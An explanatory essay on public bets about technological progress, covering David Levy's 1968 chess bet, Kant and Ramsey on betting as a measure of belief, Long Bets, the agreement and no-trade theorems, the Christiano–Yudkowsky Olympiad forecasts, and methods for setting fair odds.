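# Public bets on technological progress: how they express disagreement and what they show

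## What a public bet on technology is

A public bet on technology is an agreement, made openly between named people, that one will pay the other (or a charity) depending on what some technology can do by a certain date. People make such bets when they disagree about how fast a field will move and can't yet prove who is right, but will be able to check later. The sums are usually modest. One of the best-known bets began at a party in Edinburgh in 1968.

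### David Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, attended a workshop on artificial intelligence in Edinburgh. At a party one evening he beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leading researcher in the field, in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy had easily beaten a program from the early 1960s a few weeks earlier, and he thought the idea was nonsense. He offered to bet £500, at a time when he was earning £895 a year. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), their host Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, took half the bet and left McCarthy the other half. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that he chose the figure arbitrarily and didn't much expect McCarthy to accept.

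Others joined later. The AI researcher Seymour Papert wanted to bet on five years instead of ten. Levy told Papert that five years would be unfair to him, and Papert joined the ten-year bet for £250. Ed Kozdrowicki, who helped write the chess program COKO, bet another £250, and around 1974 Michie raised his own share from £250 to £500. Levy now stood to win or lose £1,250.

In August 1978, David Levy began a six-game match at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto against Chess 4.7, a program running on a mainframe in Minneapolis. He nearly lost the first game but managed a draw. He won the next two with slow plans that took more moves to unfold than the program could look ahead. In the fourth game, he tried a sharp, unsound opening out of curiosity and lost badly. He went back to slow plans and won the fifth, which gave him the match by 3½ to 1½ with the sixth game unplayed.

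McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter. He wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and the real progress had come from programs that searched huge numbers of positions by brute force. Michie and Papert also paid, but Kozdrowicki never did.

### Stakes, odds and the break-even probability

The sum Levy would have lost was his *stake*. The *odds* are the ratio of the two sides' stakes, here even, or 1:1; giving someone 3:1 means risking three pounds against their one. The *terms* are the written conditions that set out what each side needs to win, by when, and who decides. Levy and McCarthy had only a handshake and a date, the end of August 1978, and never wrote anything down. They also didn't name a *judge*, a person or panel to decide whether a program had beaten him. This could have led to a dispute, because Chess 4.7 did beat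 Levy in one game, almost exactly when McCarthy had predicted that some program would, and Levy mentions no agreement in 1968 that only a match would count. McCarthy didn't press the point. The *settlement*, meaning the decision on who won and the payment, went smoothly with three opponents and failed with the fourth.

How sure did Levy have to be for the bet to make sense? A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. Suppose someone stakes *S* against an opponent's *T*, with credence *p* in winning. They gain *T* with probability *p* and lose *S* with probability 1 − *p*, so their expected gain is

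*pT* − (1 − *p*)*S*

which is zero when *p* = *S* / (*S* + *T*). That value is the *break-even probability*: the party's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. For Levy's original £500 it was 500/1,000, or one half. Had he given McCarthy 3:1, risking £1,500 to win £500, it would have been three quarters.

If Levy put his chances at 90%, he would expect to gain 0.9 × £500 − 0.1 × £500 = £400. If McCarthy thought a program had a 70% chance of winning, he would also expect to gain, by £100 on his £250. Both men can willingly accept the bet because each thinks the other is mistaken. But someone who knows only the odds learns little about how large each man thinks the other's mistake is. Levy says he was absolutely certain of winning, but even odds would also have been attractive to someone who put his chances at 55%.

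### Betting as a test of belief

The idea that a bet shows what someone really believes is much older than computers. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant calls betting the usual test of whether someone firmly believes a claim or is merely persuaded of it. He describes a man who states his views as though he could not be wrong. "A bet disconcerts him," Kant writes. The man will happily risk one ducat, but at ten he first notices that he may be wrong, and he becomes very timid if he imagines staking the happiness of his whole life.

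Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager?*, explains the logic of the touchstone. If anyone who firmly believes a claim will bet on it, then a person who refuses the bet does not firmly believe it. Accepting the bet doesn't show belief, since people may bet on things they do not believe. That seems right as a reading of Kant, but the inference from refusal is less reliable than it looks when applied to actual people. A firm believer may refuse because they have no money to spare, dislike gambling, or suspect that the other side won't pay, a suspicion Kozdrowicki shows can be reasonable. A firm belief can also be wrong. Kant added that he might well bet everything he had on there being inhabitants on at least one of the visible planets, if any experience could settle the question, but nobody has found any.

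Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, used bets to measure how strongly people believe things in his essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He started from a method he considered already old, which was to propose a bet to someone and find the lowest odds they would take. The textbook chapter *Probabilism* has a modern version, in which you say how much you would pay for a bet that yields £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If your credence in rain is *x*, the bet is worth *x* pounds to you on average, so at a credence of 0.7 you should pay up to 70p. The break-even formula gives the same result, because paying 70p means risking 70p to gain 30p, and 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) is 0.7.

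Ramsey thought the method was basically sound but inexact. An extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Some people enjoy the excitement of betting and others hate it. The offer of a bet may also change the opinion it was meant to measure, as happens to Kant's man when the stake reaches ten ducats. Ramsey's remedy included a way to cancel out the effect of what the person wants to happen.

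Kant tests a person's belief by keeping the odds of a bet fixed and raising the stake, while Ramsey keeps the stake small and moves the odds until the person is indifferent. If money mattered in proportion to its amount, raising the stake would make no difference, since a bet worth taking for one ducat would be ten times as worth taking for ten. Raising it works because large losses hurt disproportionately and because people think harder when facing them. Levy staked more than half a year's pay, which shows strong conviction by Kant's test. By Ramsey's, his bet gives only a lower bound on his confidence, because nobody asked him what longer odds he would have offered.

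### Markets, forecasts and prizes

On a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. The price works like the 70p in the rain example, except that it comes from many people's trades and doesn't measure any one person's credence. A trader can usually stay anonymous and can sell before the event, whereas two named bettors have to find each other, negotiate the wording, and accept the result under their own names. That extra effort makes a market seem the better way to get a good probability, but a market does little to show whether a particular outspoken expert means what they say.

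A forecaster who stakes no money risks only reputation, and usually little of it. In 1996, for example, Levy told a magazine that the world champion Garry Kasparov could beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0 if he wanted to, and that he would stake his life on it. Kasparov lost the first game and won the match 4–2. Levy had been more careful with real money. He won a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, against the computer scientist Dan McCracken, but by 1984 he saw that the programs were gaining and decided to make no more bets.

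Levy set up a prize instead of a bet. He offered $1,000 to the first programming team to beat him in a match and asked *Omni* magazine to add $4,000. Someone who bets against an event at even odds, hoping to make money, has to think it less likely than not. The sponsor of a prize doesn't have to think so, and may hope to pay. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0, the score he had predicted. Only the sponsor of a prize can owe money, so the programmers would have owed Levy nothing if no program had ever beaten him.

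### From laboratory notebooks to Long Bets

Scientists have long bet on one another's results. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) traces the custom to 1600, when Johannes Kepler bet a rival that he could work out the orbit of Mars in eight days, but took five years. Physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center filled 33 pages of a lab notebook with about 60 wagers, including one for dinner. In 1990, the economist Julian Simon won a famous public bet on metal prices against the biologist Paul Ehrlich.

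In 2002 Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started Long Bets, a permanent website for public bets, which the Long Now Foundation operates. For a $50 fee, anyone may post a prediction about something of social or scientific importance, at least two years ahead, and a challenger can then turn it into a bet. The site's published rules require real names, an argument from each side, and at least $200 each (the minimum was $1,000 at the launch). The odds are always even. If the bettors disagree about who won, or one of them has died, the foundation decides. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice, which Kelly (2008), in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, explains as a way around laws against wagering. One of the first bets was about AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil staked $10,000 against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that before the end of 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test,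 in which it must be taken for a human in typed conversation.

The site never grew as its founders hoped. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, counted 29 bets in its first fifteen years. He blames the even odds, which shut out two people who both think an event unlikely but disagree about how unlikely, and he blames the slow growth of the money while the foundation holds it. If the stakes grow at 3% a year where a stock index fund would return 7%, a bettor who wants to do better for charity than by investing alone and giving later needs

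*p* > 1.07^*t* / (2 × 1.03^*t*)

for a bet lasting *t* years. At two years that is 54%. At ten it is 73%, and beyond about eighteen years even certainty is not enough. The growth rates are Gwern's guesses, but any gap of this sort pushes the break-even probability up every year, so the service is least attractive for the very long bets it was built to encourage. It does still draw people. Particle's *Avi Loeb Accepts Michael Shermer’s $1,000 Long Bets Challenge on Alien Confirmation* reports a recent one, on whether scientific bodies will affirm the discovery of alien life by the end of 2030.

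Most bettors do not use an institution. The blog post *Long Term Bets* recommends agreeing by email when the two sides trust each other, and using a shared investment account when there is more money or less trust. Economists' blogs did much to make such betting respectable. Econlib's *A Betting Arena* (2010) pointed readers to Long Bets because the economist Bryan Caplan admired people who bet on their ideas, and Econlib's *Advantage Kant* (2011) quoted the ducat passage as a reason to think better of Kant. After 2022, the pace of AI became a common subject for such bets.

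### What people hope a bet will do

Admirers of public bets credit them with revealing what people believe, disciplining their thinking, and leaving a record that nobody can quietly revise.

The investor Warren Buffett's bet on Long Bets tests the first claim. In 2008 he bet the firm Protégé Partners that an index fund would outperform hedge funds, after fees, over ten years. Buffett put his chance of winning at 60%, and Protégé put its own at 85%. These figures describe the disagreement well, and they cannot both be right because they add up to more than 100%. But onlookers know them because a journalist at *Fortune* reported them, not from the stakes, which were at even odds and would have looked the same if the figures had been 51% and 99%.

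Kelly gives the best testimony that betting disciplines thinking. In 1995 he bet the writer Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 that civilisation would not collapse by 2020, and in his account, printed by Baer and colleagues, he says the bet forced both men to refine beliefs they held strongly. He is hardly a neutral witness, since he later founded the website. Even the site's unchallenged predictions required a fee and a written argument, but when Gwern checked the expired ones, the false outnumbered the true by more than three to one. Giving reasons in public is evidently not enough to prevent overconfidence. These figures can't show whether facing an opponent with money works better, because nobody had bet against these predictions.

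The clearest benefit of a public bet is the record it leaves, but someone has to keep that record. Levy wrote about his bet often, yet by 2005 he could not say exactly when Kozdrowicki had joined it. Employees at Bell Labs in New Jersey entered their wagers in a book for several decades, but the book disappeared in 1990 and there was no copy.

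## Finding a difference that can be bet on

Levy and McCarthy discovered their disagreement by accident, after a game of chess at a party. Other people who disagree about a technology usually have to search for a claim they can bet on. Some economists have argued that two rational people would never find one, because each should ask why the other is so willing to bet.

### The agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have a *common prior* and their credences in an event are *common knowledge*, those credences are equal. Two people have a common prior if they would hold the same credences given the same information. A fact is common knowledge when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

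The proof takes a few lines. Let *P* be the set of situations that remain possible if one counts only what is common knowledge. The first person's private information divides *P* into separate parts, and that person knows which part is the real one. Suppose it is common knowledge that this person's credence in an event *A* is *q*₁. Then it must be *q*₁ in every part, and averaging over the parts gives

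*p*(*A* | *P*) = *q*₁

The same reasoning about the second person gives *p*(*A* | *P*) = *q*₂. With a common prior, both people have the same *p*, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

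Agreement is harder to reach if neither knows how many tosses the other saw. Someone who saw three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so neither can tell from the figure how much evidence the other has, and each may trust their own tosses more. Even then, the theorem implies that if they keep revising and exchanging their credences, they will end up with the same one. In a passage that Econlib reprints, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that this happens because someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

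### Learning from the other side's willingness

Milgrom and Stokey applied the idea to trade in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Suppose some traders have already made every exchange that suits them, and then each receives private news. The news will generally leave them with different credences, but they still can't agree on a new trade. Their only remaining motive is the hope of an advantageous bet, and the others' willingness to take the opposite side is evidence that the bet isn't advantageous. A colleague called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

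Their numerical example is easier to follow as a story. Ruth and Omar are thinking of betting a dollar each on a prototype's test. Ruth would bet that it passes, and Omar that it fails. A confidential report has graded the prototype from A to E, and each of them has heard a rumour that narrows down the grade. Both know everything in the table below, which shows how 100 such prototypes would turn out.

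| Grade | Pass | Fail | What Ruth would hear | What Omar would hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | "A or B" | "A" |
| B | 5 | 15 | "A or B" | "B or C" |
| C | 5 | 5 | "C or D" | "B or C" |
| D | 15 | 5 | "C or D" | "D or E" |
| E | 5 | 20 | "E" | "D or E" |

The actual grade is C. Ruth has heard "C or D", and 20 of the 30 prototypes with those grades pass, so her credence in a pass is 2/3. Omar has heard "B or C", and 20 of the 30 with those grades fail, so his credence in a failure is also 2/3. If they think no further, both will be happy to bet.

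Ruth might ask what she can learn from Omar's willingness to bet. If the grade is C, he thinks a failure is likely. If it is D, he has heard "D or E" and still puts the probability of failure at 25/45, or 5/9. He would want the bet in either case, so she seems to learn nothing from his willingness, and she accepts.

But Omar also reasons about Ruth. If the grade were E, she would know it and refuse to bet, because only 5 of those 25 prototypes pass. So if Omar had heard "D or E" and found Ruth willing to bet, he would infer that the grade was D, where 15 out of 20 pass, and he would refuse. Once Ruth realizes this, she knows that if Omar is willing to bet, the grade must be C, where half the prototypes pass. Her credence falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which is the break-even probability at even odds. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she withdraws.

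In *Don't Bet on It*, Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) modelled two people discussing whether to accept a proposed bet. They showed that if the two share priors, and each knows what kind of information the other might have, the discussion will reveal enough to make the bet unacceptable.

### Which assumptions fail for technology

These results depend on a common prior, on common knowledge that both people reason correctly, and on neither person having anything else to gain from the bet. All three conditions are doubtful in disputes about technology.

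The common prior is the most controversial assumption. Aumann cited the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann wasn't sure about this. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities, so his theorem might be evidence against Harsanyi. According to *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, whether it is reasonable to disagree depends crucially on this assumption.

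It is much harder to accept that shared evidence will produce agreement about a young technology than about a coin, because everyone agrees what a head shows about the coin. Levy and McCarthy could both see how weakly the chess programs of 1968 played, and they drew opposite conclusions about 1978. More evidence might not have brought them much closer. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) note that economists usually expect shared experience to remove disagreements, but that the existing results apply to people who are certain how to interpret what they see. People with rival theories of how technologies develop don't have that certainty.

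Milgrom and Stokey's theorem allows traders to start with different priors about the event, as long as they agree on how to interpret new evidence and have already made all the trades they want to make based on those priors. So two people with different priors can rationally bet, but later news should not give them a reason to bet again unless they also disagree about what the news means.

Common knowledge of the credences is less of a problem, because public debate provides it. It requires more than each person knowing the other's number. In Aumann's counterexample, there are four equally likely states, and the event is true in the first and the fourth. One person learns only whether the state is in the first pair or the second, and gives the event a probability of 1/2 either way. The other learns only whether the state is the fourth. If it is the first, the second person gives the event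 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can go on disagreeing because the second person can't rule out the third state, in which the first person would not know whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. Two people who publish their credences and answer each other remove this uncertainty.

Public debate doesn't make people trust each other's reasoning. Aumann suggests that even people who respect each other's acumen may suspect each other of systematic biases, such as ignoring unpleasant information. Someone who thinks their opponent has fallen for hype, or is in denial, will see the opponent's eagerness to bet as a symptom of that bias rather than as new information. This distrust is enough to make a bet possible, but it isn't very reassuring, since the opponent can think the same about them.

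Public bettors often have other things to gain, such as a record of who was right, attention, or fun. A programmer who bets that AI will replace programmers also gets a little insurance, because the bet pays out when their own job is at risk. The more reasons Omar has to bet, the less Ruth can infer about the report from his willingness.

The theorems still give someone considering a bet a good reason to ask why the other person wants to make it. If the other person seems to know something relevant that the first doesn't, the first should move towards their view. If both have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently, they may have a real difference to bet on.

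### Can both sides be better off?

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, raise a different objection. Economists usually approve of voluntary exchanges because they leave everyone better off. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they both gain by swapping, and neither can be wrong about their own taste. Suppose instead that Ann puts the chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year at 2/3, Bill puts it at 1/3, and they bet a dollar each. Each expects to end up with $1.33. Together they expect to gain 67 cents from a bet that produces nothing, and they can't both be right about the probability.

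Gilboa and colleagues accept some deals between people with different beliefs. In another of their examples, Agnes gives her start-up a 90% chance of making $10 million but doesn't want to risk $1 million of her own. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30% but is still glad to supply the million in return for half the profit. They would both want this deal even if they both believed 90%, because it moves the risk to someone who can bear it. Gilboa and colleagues propose that a deal counts as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and would still prefer it under some single shared belief. The oil bet fails this test because any probability that favours Ann is bad for Bill. If betting has any cost, such as the $50 fee at Long Bets, at least one of them would expect to lose under any shared belief.

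This seems right about the money. One reply is that a public bet also informs people who have no stake in it. Onlookers who can't judge a technical argument can at least see what each side committed to and who turned out to be right. If the bettors also care about informing onlookers, the bet can pass the proposed test. Suppose Ann and Bill each value having the question settled in public at five cents. If both thought the probability was 1/2, neither would expect to gain or lose money, but each would still be five cents better off.

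The reply is a better argument for publishing forecasts than for staking money on them, since two published credences would give onlookers much the same record. The stakes help only if they make people state their credences more honestly or carefully. The objection also matters less when the sums are small and the bettors use their own money. Gilboa and colleagues focus mainly on financial markets, and consider the case for restrictions especially strong for institutions that manage other people's money.

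### The search for a crux

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change at least one side's mind. To look for one, each person can list events in the next few years that their own view makes likely and the other's makes unlikely. Both then write down a credence for each event, ideally before they argue about it, because the argument may close the gap. If it does, they have learned something without a bet. They keep the questions where their credences still differ and ask what each would conclude from either answer.

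Finding a difference that can be bet on is harder than it sounds, as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky found. The two, both well-known researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, had long disagreed about how it would arrive. Christiano expected fairly gradual progress, with AI visibly speeding up the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected much more abrupt progress. In late 2021 they debated this at length and tried to find a near-term event on which they would give different odds.

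Yudkowsky named several developments he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own: the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the end of the world, average programmers earning $10 million a year, or someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he couldn't see how Yudkowsky would collect until just before the world ended. He didn't expect many $10 million programmers himself, and he didn't expect a $10 trillion model until after the danger had become critical. He remarked that worldviews are rarely falsified and more often "modestly undermined", and he suggested less extreme versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion.

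They also looked for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

They did find a difference about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Some researchers had proposed a "grand challenge" of building an AI that could win a gold medal. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gives both men's forecasts. His own changed a good deal after he looked up past problems and medal thresholds, and he settled on 8% for a gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as usually problem 6, in one of those years. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on it, put the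 chance of a gold at 16% or more.

Yudkowsky then noticed that the challenge required the developers to release their program publicly before the contest began. He thought this requirement could make a forecast technically false even if the capability existed, so he restated his claim as a probability above 16% that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. In Christiano's summary, the question became whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under the challenge's time limits. The two men staked credit with their readers, which Christiano measured in bits of evidence, and named no sum of money, so by a strict definition they made opposing public forecasts rather than a bet.

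Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, so Long Bets' even odds would not have suited them. Christiano was also uneasy about holding the more extreme position, and would have preferred his forecast to be closer to 50% and Yudkowsky's to be the contrarian one. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him, but a reader thought most people working in deep learning would give a gold medal an even higher probability than Yudkowsky did.

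### How good a crux was it?

Christiano wrote down in advance what he would conclude if he lost. His credence that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his credence in an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second pair of numbers can be used to check how much the question mattered to the original debate. His present credence has to equal the average of his two possible future ones, weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is. If *x* is his credence in an abrupt takeoff after no AI has won gold,

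0.30 = 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.92 × *x*

which makes *x* about 0.28. A gold medal would have moved him by 20 points, but the result he expected would have moved him by less than two. By his own numbers the question was a crux, though he thought it very unlikely that the answer would make much difference.

He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it gave little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was hardly any past trend to extrapolate. He thought many other questions would bear on those matters, but the two men hadn't been able to find one they disagreed on.

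Even within mathematics, a gold medal was an imperfect measure. Christiano was more confident that the hardest Olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard pattern, were very hard for machines. Human contestants who solve such problems tend to be the ones who win gold, but a machine might win without solving any, because in some years four or five of the problems can be solved by routine methods. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest estimated that in 2015 a program built for the purpose could have scored 35 of the 42 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem. Christiano thought most of the probability of a gold came from the chance that the problems in one of four contests would happen to suit machines.

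### The results of July 2025

Google DeepMind came close in 2024, when its systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver. But people had first translated the problems into formal language, and the developer Simon Willison recounts that the systems took up to three days over some of them, which broke the time limit. Christiano had in any case said that a silver would not count for either side. He had put the chance of a bronze or silver at perhaps 20%, much higher than the chance of a gold.

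In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces OpenAI's stated conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs in ordinary language. According to Willison, Google DeepMind's model also had no tools or internet access, but its developers had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

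Both results met the time limit. The requirement for public release would have been a problem, since these were experimental models inside companies, but Yudkowsky's rewording had removed it. The grand challenge also involved computer-checkable formal proofs, which neither company's model wrote. A user on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reported that Christiano had said he would concede in either case.

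Some readers at first doubted the evidence. OpenAI had not cooperated with the IMO on testing its model, as other companies had, and a comment under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* questioned whether its medal was legitimate. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday. One reader of Christiano's post thought that OpenAI's result did not quite meet the bet's standards yet, but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. The market later resolved to yes, and another reader noted that Christiano had confirmed it.

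Christiano's other forecast held up better. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the first five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. This resembles the lucky year that Christiano had worried about. But OpenAI said it had used general-purpose techniques rather than a model built for the contest, so the win didn't come from the kind of specialised solver the jury member had in mind.

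By then at least one reader had "lost track" of what had caused the disagreement. The same reader thought people had treated two of Christiano's beliefs as one, that powerful AI was a long way off and that it would arrive smoothly. The complaint seems fair, because a gold medal in 2025 is some evidence that AI is moving faster than Christiano expected, but fast progress can be smooth, and a single result can't show whether it was. Christiano had said much of this beforehand, in the same post as the forecasts. People who remembered only the two percentages could easily think the bet had tested the whole debate.

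### When a dispute is not ready

One sign that a dispute isn't ready for a bet is that both sides expect the same things to happen in the next few years, as Christiano and Yudkowsky's long search for a bet shows. They were even optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. When two people disagree completely about the eventual outcome but agree about the near term, any question that can be settled soon will be either one they agree on or one that hardly matters to them. They can still publish the forecasts they share, and if those fail, both will have to explain why.

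Other disputes are about values or the meaning of a word. Whether it would be good for AI to replace most human work is closer to Alice's preference for apples than to the price of oil, so no event will show that either side was mistaken. Disputes about meaning can be harder to notice. Levy and McCarthy could bet on whether a program would win at chess, but McCarthy's remark about brute force suggests that they couldn't have bet on whether it was intelligent without first agreeing on what would count. A simple check is to describe a possible future in detail and ask both people what they would say about it. If they agree on what happened and differ only over what to call it, more precise terms won't turn their argument into a bet about technology.

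The no-trade argument applies most directly when one side has inside knowledge. If one side works at a company that is about to announce a result, the other should treat an offer to bet as a hint about the announcement. Employers may also have rules against such bets. Even the suspicion of inside knowledge can prevent a deal. Morris shows in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that when two people have different priors and each may also have private information, there can be a range of odds at which neither will bet on either side, though each would bet for or against the event at good enough odds. Someone who turns down a bet at the odds offered may therefore have a definite opinion but be wary of what the other person knows.

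But people can overestimate what insiders know. Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad result, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that a colleague asked in Wei's first week when a model would win gold. Wei thought gold in 2025 was really unlikely. The remedy is for both sides to share whatever private information they are free to share, then restate their credences. If one of them can't share it, it is better to choose another question.

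## Setting the odds and reading beliefs from them

Two people with different credences on a question still have to agree on odds before they can bet, and usually a range of odds would suit them both. Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money on their Olympiad forecasts, but suppose they had traded a contract that pays $100 if an AI wins gold. The contract is worth $8 at Christiano's credence of 8% and $16 at Yudkowsky's, taken as exactly 16%. If Christiano sells it to Yudkowsky for $12, each expects to gain $4. Christiano, for example, receives $12 for a promise that he thinks will cost him $8 on average. The trade is equivalent to a bet in which Yudkowsky stakes $12 against Christiano's $88.

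Yudkowsky and Christiano would both expect to gain at any price between $8 and $16. At a price of *x* dollars, Yudkowsky expects to gain 16 − *x* dollars and Christiano expects to gain *x* − 8. These gains always add up to $8, so the odds only determine how they split it.

### Splitting the difference

The simplest choice of odds is the midpoint of the two credences, which gives both sides the same expected gain. Halmeš (2025), in *Jakub Halmeš's Shortform*, looked for a fair bet between someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it 40%, and found that stakes of $100 and $42.86 would give each an expected gain of $14.29. A reader pointed out that these stakes correspond to a probability of 30%, halfway between the two. Another reader doubted that this made the bet "fair", since both people would be glad to bet at any odds between their credences, and a dollar may matter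 more to one of them. The expected gains are also unequal relative to the amounts staked. In the Olympiad example, Yudkowsky would expect to gain $4 on a stake of $12, and Christiano would expect to gain $4 on a stake of $88.

Some people prefer the geometric mean of the odds. A credence of 8% is odds of 8:92, or about 0.087, and 16% is 16:84, or about 0.190. The square root of their product is about 0.129, which converts back to a price of $11.40. At that price, Yudkowsky expects to gain $4.60 and Christiano $3.40. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* proposed 9:1 as roughly the geometric mean of the two credences, but that is a price of $10, which would give Yudkowsky $6 of the $8 total expected gain.

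The two methods differ more when one credence is tiny. If one person's credence is one in a thousand and the other's is one in ten, the midpoint is about 5%, while the geometric mean is about 1%, roughly ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher. The geometric mean may summarize the two opinions better. For a bet, the midpoint seems the better default, because the parties are dividing an expected gain in money, and the geometric mean would give almost all of it to the person with the higher credence.

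### What happens when someone misreports

Both methods depend on people stating their credences honestly, but people can gain by misstating them. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* gives an example. Artem thinks rain tomorrow is 80% likely, and Baani thinks it is 60% likely. They agree to bet at the midpoint, 70%, with Artem risking $10 on rain and Baani risking $4.29 against it. Each expects to gain $1.43. If Artem instead waits until Baani has said 60% and then claims to believe 65%, the midpoint falls to 62.5% and Baani has to risk $6 against the same $10. By their real credences, Artem now expects to gain $2.80 and Baani $0.40.

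Writing the numbers down at the same time makes it harder for bettors to shade their stated credences toward each other's, though anyone who can guess the other's credence can still do it. Shading can also backfire. If Artem shades his number to 65% while Baani shades hers to 75%, each appears to be on the wrong side of the bet.

The bettors could instead let one person name the odds and the other choose a side. *Even Odds* opens with such a proposal, and the person asked to name the odds turns it down. To avoid being exploited, that person would have to name odds that match their own credence, and at those odds they would expect to gain nothing. A reader who had worked in finance suggested quoting two prices, for example offering to buy a $1 contract at 40 cents or sell it at 60. The gap protects the person quoting, but two people who disagree only slightly won't bet.

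### Bets built from a scoring rule

A *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster based on the probability they stated and the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster can maximize their expected score only by stating their true credence. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) describes an obvious rule that is not strictly proper, which pays a forecaster one dollar for each percentage point they gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes an event is 65% likely and says so expects 0.65 × $65 + 0.35 × $35 = $54.50, but they would expect $65 if they claimed to be certain it would happen.

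The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, removes this incentive. It charges a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone with credence *p* who states *r* expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what they say. The second is smallest, at zero, when *r* = *p*.

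*Even Odds* turns this into a bet between two people. In a reader's restatement, the two agree on a sum *d*, and after the event each pays the other *d* times their own penalty. Suppose *d* is $10 for Artem and Baani. If it rains, Artem owes 10 × 0.2² = $0.40 and Baani owes 10 × 0.4² = $1.60, so Artem gains $1.20. If it stays dry, Artem owes $6.40 and Baani owes $3.60, so Artem loses $2.80. The odds are the same as at the midpoint, and each expects to gain 40 cents. But now the size of the bet also depends on what they say. If Artem claims 65%, he gets better odds on a much smaller bet, winning about 38 cents if it rains and losing about 63 cents if it stays dry.

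The table shows Artem's expected gain by his true credence of 80%.

| How they set the bet | Artem says 80% | Artem says 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, Artem risks $10 | $1.43 | $2.80 |
| Geometric mean of odds, Artem risks $10 | $1.27 | $2.79 |
| Quadratic rule, *d* = $10 | $0.40 | $0.18 |

The protection disappears if they change the stakes afterwards. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* gives an example in which Artem says 65%, then calls the amounts ridiculously low and suggests multiplying them by ten. That raises his expected gain to $1.75. If they scale up the stakes until he risks $10, the bet is the same as the midpoint bet and the lie is worth $2.80 again. So the two should fix *d* before either mentions a probability, and should not change the resulting stakes.

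In practice, people dislike how small the stakes are. One reader of *Even Odds* tried the method in two places, and in one, two prominent users refused to use it again for this reason. Someone who puts the probability at 50% can never stake more than a quarter of *d*, however certain the other side is.

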